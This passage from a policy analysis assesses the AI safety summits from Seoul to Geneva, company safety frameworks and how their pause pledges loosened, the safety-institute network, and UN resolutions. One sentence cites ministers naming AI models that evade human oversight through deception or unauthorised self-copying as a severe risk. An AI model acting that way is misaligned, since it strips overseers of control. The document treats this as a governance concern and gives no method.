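| Deadline | None | Proposals before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | The Paris summit |

The ministerial list is the Bletchley list without Brazil, China and Ireland, and with Mexico and New Zealand added. In its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government noted that Chinese officials, academics and companies had still attended in person. It looked forward to "continued engagement" but gave no reason for China's absence from the list. The leaders' text includes a line on promoting "democratic values", which Beijing would have struggled to accept, but the ministerial statement has no such line.

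The smaller group agreed on more detail than the countries at Bletchley, which had named only broad fields of risk. Ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks without safeguards: meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by a model copying itself without permission.

But the press release overstated what governments would do about these risks. It described governments as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement, ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The proposals score 0 for obligation, because a government can't break an ambition, and 1 for precision. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contains no such thresholds.

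The companies promised more than the governments did. Each agreed to publish a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. The framework would set out the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, how the company would keep risks below them, and what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A note to the text reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

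The promise to publish a framework by a known date scores 1 for obligation and 2 for precision, which makes it the firmest from either summit. The pledge to halt scores 1 for both obligation and precision, because a halt is recognisable but each company sets its own thresholds. Both promises score 0 for delegation because no outside body can rule that a company has broken them, although the text encourages companies to consult their home governments.

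### Who published a framework, and what the frameworks contain

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked the sixteen original signatories when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025 and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks down the same tracker's results into six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied partly and six that had fallen short. The Midas Project also graded the companies, giving Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F.

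The record looks better if only published documents are counted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research group that tests AI models and helped to originate these policies, lists twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025. Two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the original sixteen, so ten of the sixteen had published one. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR had listed the same twelve in March, so none of the six that missed the deadline had caught up nine months later. There is no sign that any of them faced consequences.

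The Paris deadline seems to have prompted Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI to publish their frameworks, since all four did so in the first ten days of February 2025. xAI released a draft on the last possible day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit and would surely have kept them without the deadline.

Most frameworks centre on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require a company to have certain protections in place if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs strong defences against theft before anyone trains it further. The company typically tests for the capability first, adds protections, and then assesses the remaining risk.

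In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, nine have the capability thresholds agreed in Seoul, and eight of those belong to original signatories. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, all from original signatories. Eight have conditions for halting development, but two of these are from Magic and NVIDIA, which were not original signatories. All sixteen original signatories had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain, but by the end of 2025 only six had published a framework with conditions for halting development.

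The most detailed assessment of quality is less flattering still. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One of the researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, led the development of the standard they applied, so the low scores partly reflect demanding criteria that the companies never agreed to meet. Comparing the companies with each other avoids that problem. A framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

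They found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. That falls short of the companies' own condition in the Seoul text that it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions to pause.

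The scores are based only on the text of the frameworks. The researchers point out that a company's practices could be better or worse than those it publishes.

### How the pledges to pause have loosened

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons for it, so revising a framework is not in itself a breach.

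Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how much a pledge can change over successive revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute, compares the versions. In the first, from September 2023, Anthropic would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, if Anthropic couldn't meet the required standard at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and another named officer could approve substitutes that gave the same level of assurance. Version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training if a model reached a certain level before adequate security was ready.

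Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral pause. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model for safety only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, and only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in some security emergencies.

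Anthropic argued that a single company can't usefully bind itself while its rivals go ahead, so it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

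The critics have the stronger case on the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained itself at length, which satisfies the clause on transparency. But the companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, and they attached no condition about competitors. A pause that lapses when a rival catches up is hard to reconcile with that wording.

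Other leading developers have made related changes. Zhu notes that the second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a similar comparison with competitors. It also loosened the threshold for models that speed up AI research, from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to an acceleration from "historical rates", while the company described its capability levels as "sharpened". If each company measures its risk against the others, one company's lower standard can lead the rest to lower theirs.

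Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies to see whether this was typical. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. That share falls to a little under half of all changes when 173 new commitments are included, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. The additions also don't cancel out the losses, since a new reporting procedure can't replace a promise to stop.

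Companies were often unclear about what they had changed. When a company published an account of a revision, readers could not have identified 64% of the material changes from it, although the account mentioned the relevant group of commitments for about half of those. xAI did not explain any of its four revisions, including one that replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with the possibility of sharing information with outside testers. Its failure to explain these revisions looks like a plain breach of the Seoul clause on explaining changes.

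These percentages should be read with caution, because language models did most of the coding and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so Anthropic's own products helped to judge its policy. They agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. The change in the pause pledges doesn't depend on the coding, because the quotations from the frameworks are enough to establish it.

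### The International AI Safety Report

The "State of the Science" report that the UK announced at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Independent researchers write the text, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The UK's institute has provided the secretariat.

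The report summarises what researchers know about the capabilities of general-purpose AI, its risks, and the methods for managing them. It cannot recommend policies. The closest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, while Bengio's writers have the final say over theirs. This protects the text from the bargaining over wording that weakens many declarations. It also means that governments can accept a finding without taking on any obligation.

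The 2026 edition is barred from making recommendations, but it can help regulators draw their own conclusions by describing what a company's framework requires and how strong the evidence is that a safeguard works. It can't recommend that a company pause or that a government set a threshold, which is the question ministers left open in Seoul.

By step 5, the report is the clearest success of the two summits. The chair's statement described a recognisable product, and three versions of it exist. The report also passes step 6, since probably no one would have assembled such a broad group of experts without the UK's money and staff. Government support has been less steady. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had withheld its backing from the second edition, which was published anyway. It would be much harder to show that the report has caused any government to act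 differently. The UN has since created its own scientific panel, with a broader membership.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The other lasting product grew out of the annex to the leaders' declaration in Seoul, in which ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network of public bodies working on AI safety. The wording was weaker than most of the Bletchley text. It scores 0 for obligation, and 1 for precision because one can check whether a network exists.

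The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy, which had backed the annex, were not among them, and Kenya was a new addition. China, whose presence had made Bletchley notable, was not a member of the network, the main body for technical cooperation.

The members' most tangible work together has been a series of tests. In the first, a pilot for the San Francisco meeting, institutes ran the same evaluations on one of Meta's openly available models and compared results. Later rounds covered how well safeguards hold up in different languages, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The tests were mainly meant to improve the methods. If two institutes test the same model and get different results because one phrased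 its questions differently, neither result is a sound basis for regulation. The tests are useful groundwork, but they give the network no power over any developer.

Governments renamed these bodies as their priorities changed. In February 2025 the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and in June the US turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. None of the three names now includes the word "safety." The technical work continued, and focusing on measurement may well make it easier to keep the US government involved. The network's new name also describes more narrowly what its members have in common, since governments can agree on how to measure a risk without agreeing to reduce it.

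### A productive phase, or cheap promises

The table below applies the rest of the test to the promises that anyone can check. The scores are for obligation, precision and delegation, in that order.

| Promise | Score | Delivery | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments support a scientific report (Bletchley chair's statement) | 1, 1, 0 | Done | Unlikely |
| Governments build a network of institutes (Seoul annex) | 0, 1, 0 | Done, with a new name and a narrower focus | Partly; the UK and US had already agreed to work together |
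| Governments develop proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | 0, 1, 0 | No shared thresholds in the Paris text | Does not arise |
| Companies publish frameworks by Paris | 1, 2, 0 | Partly done: 10 of the original 16 | Yes for three; probably not for several others |
| Companies explain changes to their approach | 1, 1, 0 | Partly done | Unclear |
| Companies halt models whose risks they can't contain | 1, 1, 0 | Unknown; companies judge their own thresholds | Unclear |

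A supporter of the summits can point out that no other AI diplomacy produced so much so quickly. Within about fifteen months of Bletchley, a scientific report had come out, a network of institutes was working, and most leading developers had publicly explained when they would consider a model too dangerous. On this view, the weak wording of the original texts matters less, much as the vague Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mattered mainly for what followed. Bengio took a similar view of the company promises. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, he welcomed the commitment to halt models, but he told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

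The sceptical reading is that governments and companies promised only what was easy for them to do. Governments agreed to study risks and to meet again. Companies agreed to write documents, set their own limits and judge for themselves whether they had exceeded them. Earlier pledges to the White House, which sixteen companies joined between July 2023 and July 2024, give this reading some support. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66% for keeping their promises, while the other ten companies averaged about 41%. The forum's members include the largest developers, several of which were already doing much of what the pledges described.

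What was delivered supports the sceptics on motive and the supporters on results. The report succeeded because one government was willing to run it. The frameworks appeared because each company could publish its own without waiting for anyone else. The thresholds, which required many governments to agree to constrain their own industries, did not appear. Only one of the companies' promises could make a developer lose its lead, and Anthropic, long the most highly rated of the signatories, has since made that promise conditional.

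The frameworks may yet matter more than the summit texts did, because legislators have adopted the idea. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within thirty days. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send their frameworks and updates to the EU's AI Office. For companies under the Californian law, the duty to publish now scores 2 for obligation. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Each company still writes its own framework, so it has a reason to keep its promises vague.

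## The Paris and New Delhi summits: a wider agenda and two refusals to sign

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The announced aims were to give more people access to safe and reliable AI, reduce the technology's environmental impact, and make global governance effective and inclusive. Officials prepared the meeting in five groups, which covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance. Frontier risk had been nearly the whole agenda at Bletchley, but in Paris it was one part of the work on trust.

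Much of the Paris summit was about investment. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, most of it private. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, then presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Neither investment depended on what governments agreed in the summit's text.

### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, like the earlier summits' texts. Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, promoting good jobs and sustainability, reducing market concentration and improving the coordination of international governance. It also lists "safe" among six qualities it promises for AI.

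The statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but does not mention that the companies' safety frameworks were due the day the Paris summit opened. It names no dangerous capability. The only specific risk that governments undertake to "keep addressing" is the risk to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated content.

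Little was left to negotiate by the time leaders arrived in Paris, though governments that still disliked the summit statement could refuse to endorse it. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 4 February, already asked member states to approve the text as a non-binding instrument. Three days later, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) circulated it again with "a minor update in the title".

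Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries as signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 in total, including China and the Vatican, so a few probably joined late. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

### Two different reasons for refusing

The US government didn't publish a formal explanation, so the best guide is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, and argued that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He complained about foreign rules that burden American technology companies and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

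Several things about the statement fit badly with that speech, including its support for new UN bodies, its line on market concentration and China's signature. But Vance didn't object to any particular sentence, so we can't tell which deletions, if any, would have won American support.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but its spokesperson complained that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The UK joined separate initiatives in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it wasn't objecting to the environmental agenda itself.

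The United States objected to regulation, while Britain thought the text lacked substance. Spelling out how global governance would work might have satisfied the British, but it would probably have made the text even less acceptable to the Americans.

Critics outside government made a complaint closer to Britain's. According to Time, the summits were originally meant to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Many people who had supported that purpose thought the Paris summit had abandoned it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously.

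Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the Paris statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul (*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, 2025). The statement refers to those summits, but its content hardly builds on them, because it leaves out the severe risks that ministers had started to define in Seoul.

### What France launched and what became of it

The most concrete sentence in the Paris statement reports that founding members had already launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* describes it as a way to connect public and private projects and reduce digital divides. The platform became Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that began with $400 million in pledges and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, and that now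 has its own staff and chief executive. A fair test of the platform would be how much of the pledged money has reached projects and what those projects have built.

The statement also welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy, and the International Energy Agency opened one in April 2025. ROOST, a non-profit also launched at the summit, develops free tools that websites can use to detect harmful content, such as child abuse material. In October 2025 it worked with OpenAI to release an open model that classifies such content.

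These projects count as results and weaken the claim that Paris produced only words, but none of them required anyone to sign the statement. France, a few partners and some foundations could have launched the platform at any conference, although the summit gave them an audience and a deadline. The projects also have little to do with the risks that the summits were first held to address.

### How India wrote a text that almost everyone could endorse

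India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, openly focused on the use of AI. India organised it around three "sutras", or guiding principles (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or themes, such as skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing power. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the organising idea from "AI safety" to adoption and development.

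The final text appears in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). India made it easy to endorse in several ways:

- It used the word "voluntary" ten times in a text of about two pages, and "non-binding" three times.
- It put the more specific material into separate documents and platforms, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a collection of security tools called the Trusted AI Commons. Participants mostly "take note" of these. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2001 that this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so by that convention a government could endorse the declaration without supporting the charter.
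- It qualified cooperation with phrases such as "respecting national sovereignty" and "respecting national laws".
- It left out most of the subjects that governments had argued about in Paris. The words "safety", "risk", "governance" and "human rights" don't appear anywhere in the declaration. Nor do "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement.

Negotiations on the declaration ended before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a version dated 10 February that is already marked "revised" and differs from the final text only in spelling, grammar and the blank spaces for the list of endorsers. The EU again treated the declaration as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

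India published the declaration a day late. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, already had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. The wording had hardly changed for over a week, so India probably used the extra day to collect more signatures.

### How many endorsed it

Press reports give different totals because more countries joined after the first count. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, the same total of 88 given in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh brought the total to 89, the number on the embassy's list. Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought it to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and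 global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The final count is therefore 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. It does not include the Vatican or the African Union, which had both signed in Paris.

The American endorsement didn't mean that Washington now supported global rules. The declaration was about the spread of AI, which suited a government that wanted to export it. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told NBC News, "Every country will want to chart their own AI destiny" (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). He also announced an AI programme within the Peace Corps and new World Bank funding for countries to buy AI systems. Brookings notes that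 US officials promoted American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build their own capabilities.

### What disappeared between Paris and New Delhi

Two major AI powers refused to sign the Paris text but accepted the New Delhi text a year later, so comparing the two gives a rough test of how drafting affects support. The passages below cover similar ground.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
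|---|---|---|
| The AI that governments want | "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Risk | "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" |
| The UN | "reaffirmed the commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" | "In complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" |
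| Environment | "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" | "the importance of developing energy efficient AI systems" |
| Large companies | "avoiding market concentration" | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Earlier summits | "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" | No mention |

Much of the language dropped from the declaration is language the US government would have disliked. The declaration does not mention the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI, to which Washington objected. It replaces sustainability with efficiency, which a government can support simply to save electricity. It also omits the earlier line on market concentration.

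The same comparison makes the British position harder to understand. The UK said it refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 because the text was unclear about governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi text has even less on both. It doesn't discuss global governance, and its main sentence on security suggests that governments have yet to work out what the problem is. If the UK's stated reasons were its only ones, it should have refused again. Perhaps the British government expected less of a summit that was never presented as being about governance, or found refusal less attractive once the US had decided to endorse.

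The summits also differed in more than the wording of their texts. The host had changed, and India was an important market and partner for both countries. The Trump administration had been in office for only three weeks at the time of the Paris summit, and a year later it had a policy of exporting American AI. Isolating the effect of the wording would have required the same governments to consider both texts at the same time. The comparison does show that the US government was willing to endorse a multilateral text on AI, provided that the text required very little.

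Leaving out frontier risk may not have been necessary to get the three governments on one list. In 2023, all three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm. Vance's speech suggests that the new US administration would have resisted similar language, but India built its summit around development and may never have asked for it.

### The commitments in the two texts

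The six-step test leaves few sentences to score in either text. The scores are again for obligation, precision and delegation.

| Wording | Score | Delivery | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris: governments reaffirm a commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | 1, 1, 0 | Done; resolution in August 2025, first session of the dialogue in July 2026 | Yes; UN members had already promised both in 2024 |
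| Paris: "We will keep addressing" risks to information integrity | 1, 0, 0 | Nobody could say | Does not arise |
| Paris: welcome for an observatory on AI and energy | 0, 1, 0 | Done in April 2025 | Probably |
| New Delhi: "we will work to foster shared understanding" | 1, 0, 0 | Nobody could say | Does not arise |
| New Delhi: "take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI" | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing to deliver | Does not arise |
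| New Delhi: "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" | 1, 0, 0 | Nobody could say | Does not arise |

Governments kept the one working commitment in the Paris statement, but they had copied it from the UN's Global Digital Compact. The New Delhi declaration contains no working commitments and ends with participants looking forward to turning their aspirations "into concrete actions". Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

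The New Delhi summit came slightly closer to its host's aims than the Paris summit did. India wanted wide agreement on spreading the benefits of AI, and it got 91 endorsements. France wanted effective global governance, but two of the governments most important to that goal refused to sign.

Companies made separate promises in New Delhi, as they had in Seoul. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, treats the frontier developers' voluntary commitments as part of a light-touch approach to regulation. The Indian government described two commitments, under which companies would publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and improve testing of their models in more languages and cultural settings.

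These are recognisable acts, so they would score about 1 for precision, and they could be useful to a country with as many languages as India. But companies can keep these commitments without holding back a model, whereas in Seoul they promised to halt development if a risk became unmanageable. DGA Group expects the summit's impact to depend on whether governments and industry carry out their commitments before the next summit in 2027, which would be a sensible time to check.

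### More endorsers, less about danger

Twenty-eight countries supported the Bletchley text, at least 58 supported the Paris text and 89 supported the New Delhi text. Over the same period, the texts moved from catastrophic harm to information integrity and then to "potential security aspects". It looks as though the drafters weakened the content to get more countries to sign.

The trade changed the subject matter, though, and hardly changed the obligations, since the smaller group at Bletchley hadn't made a working commitment either. But the hosts in Seoul could build on the Bletchley group's account of the danger, and it's hard to see what a future host could build on the New Delhi sentence about security.

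The case for the wider agenda starts with the fact that most countries have no company that can build a frontier model. For a health ministry in Senegal or Fiji, the immediate questions are whether it can afford computing power, whether a model works in local languages and whether anyone has the training to use it. Such governments have little reason to attend a summit about the internal policies of a few American and Chinese firms. Access also matters for safety in the long run, because a country without engineers or computers can't test a model before its hospitals start using it. Fortune reports that many people hoped New Delhi would help middle powers shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to American and Chinese companies.

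That is a good argument for a summit about access but a weaker one for dropping frontier risk, because countries without a frontier developer are still exposed to that risk. An engineered disease or an AI-assisted attack on banks would not stay in the developer's country. A country without a developer can't regulate the company, inspect its models or threaten to move it elsewhere, so an international meeting is one of the few places where it could ask for protection. It can discuss skills and infrastructure at the World Bank or the International Telecommunication Union, but the summits were unusual in bringing frontier developers and governments together to discuss dangerous models.

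The New Delhi text also does little for access. It doesn't promise a specific amount of computing power or money, or a number of trained officials, and the charter on access is one of the documents that participants only note. If India had traded the language on risk for a funded programme with a deadline, poorer countries might reasonably have preferred the trade. According to Fortune, the week was "big on investment", but that money came from companies, which decided for themselves where to spend it.

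### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority reintroduces the word "safe". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit.

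The plans are also modest in budget and in the rank of those invited. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about six million Swiss francs. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government. A minister who works on AI all year may be better placed to negotiate details.

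Albert Rösti, the responsible member of the Swiss government, has said that the aim is a joint declaration, which governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later. Almost any text would meet that aim. In Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), he also argues for minimal regulation and wants companies to set most standards themselves.

Switzerland also wants continuity between summits. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), Rösti wants "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". In the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, communications officials likewise said they hoped to carry forward the outcomes of earlier summits. This would fill a gap, because the New Delhi declaration didn't mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, or review what governments and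 companies had promised there. Even a short public list of past promises and their status would be new to the series.

Members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament have asked the government to put global risks at the centre of the summit and work towards results that others can check. One of these members warns in the column *Parldigi direkt* against a summit that ends with nothing but a pleasant group photograph (Andrey, 2026).

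In November 2026 the Swiss government opposed one motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). But it was willing to accept other motions that would have Switzerland actively seek coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models and support a network for independent evaluation and verification, as cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports.

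The National Council, the lower house, votes on those motions next, and a motion binds the government only after both chambers pass it. Even then, Switzerland would only have to seek the standards, and the other governments in Geneva could refuse them.

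## The United Nations: resolutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states, far more than have attended any AI summit, and its resolutions pass in the name of the whole body. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on AI within four months, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first and China the second.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

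The Assembly adopted the American text on 21 March 2024. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the resolution "just the first step" and said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", although about seventy had only refrained from objecting.

The General Assembly resolution's language on regulation is mild. It "encourages" members to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", as quoted in *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development* from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

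China's resolution, on helping countries build AI capacity, followed on 1 July. Its early co-sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, and the United States was not yet among the co-sponsors in the draft of 25 June (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, 2024). According to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), member states held four rounds of consultations, and more than 140 countries had signed on as co-sponsors by the time the resolution was adopted. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, a Chinese commentary from 2026, says the two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions.

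Neither government published a list of its concessions, so we have to infer them from the texts. The American resolution linked safe AI to the UN's development goals and to closing the digital divide, which gave poorer countries a reason to support it. China endorsed a text about human rights and "trustworthy" AI. In July the United States accepted the Chinese resolution's call for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment" (quoted in Zhang, 2024, *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*).

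That phrase could have been awkward for the United States, which was restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the resolution and then strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. But because the phrase names no country or measure, the United States could accept it and keep its restrictions, while China could still quote it against them.

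The United States and China probably supported each other's resolutions mostly because they had little to lose by agreeing. Both resolutions were recommendations, and Fu described the American one as "more general" and China's as focused on capacity-building, so neither displaced the other. Each government also gained the other's endorsement of language it could reuse in later drafts. Any country that objected would have had to oppose more than 120 co-sponsors.

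### From the Global Digital Compact to a resolution with details

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad programme of reform, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the Compact, governments decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the design of both for later.

The Assembly's president gave that job to the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, as Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reports. Consultations began on 17 January 2025. The timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that delegations went through the first full draft five times before the ambassadors produced the first of four revisions. The Assembly adopted a sixth version on 26 August.

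The table compares the versions. Its entries for the first two drafts are based on summaries by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy (*Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*), and the rest are based on the texts of the later versions.

| Version (2025) | Who chooses the panel | Political text to follow from the Dialogue | Staff and money |
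|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General names 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Co-chairs' summary only | A secretariat drawing on three named UN bodies |
| First revision, 15 May | A 20-member appointment committee, half elected by governments and half picked by the Secretary-General | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt | The same three bodies |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the later review of the Compact | "Within existing resources", no body named |
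| Third revision, 24 June | As above | A separate Assembly resolution | Existing resources |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As above | A negotiated declaration | Existing resources |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As above | Consultations on "common understandings" | Existing resources |

### What the negotiators cut

In June, the second revision of the draft resolution reduced the Dialogue's mandate to discussion. Under the first revision, the Dialogue was to "promote" cooperation and transparency, "foster" compatible rules and strengthen safe AI systems. From the second revision on, it was a place to "discuss", "share best practices" and "facilitate" discussions. The second revision also deleted a proposed Plenary on AI, a standing body under the Assembly that would have met twice a year, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Without the Plenary,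 governments have no regular meeting on AI at which they could take decisions.

The second revision also described the panel's annual report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it may inform governments but not tell them what to do. The summaries of the earlier drafts don't mention a power to make recommendations, so the negotiators may have ruled out a possible power rather than removed an existing one.

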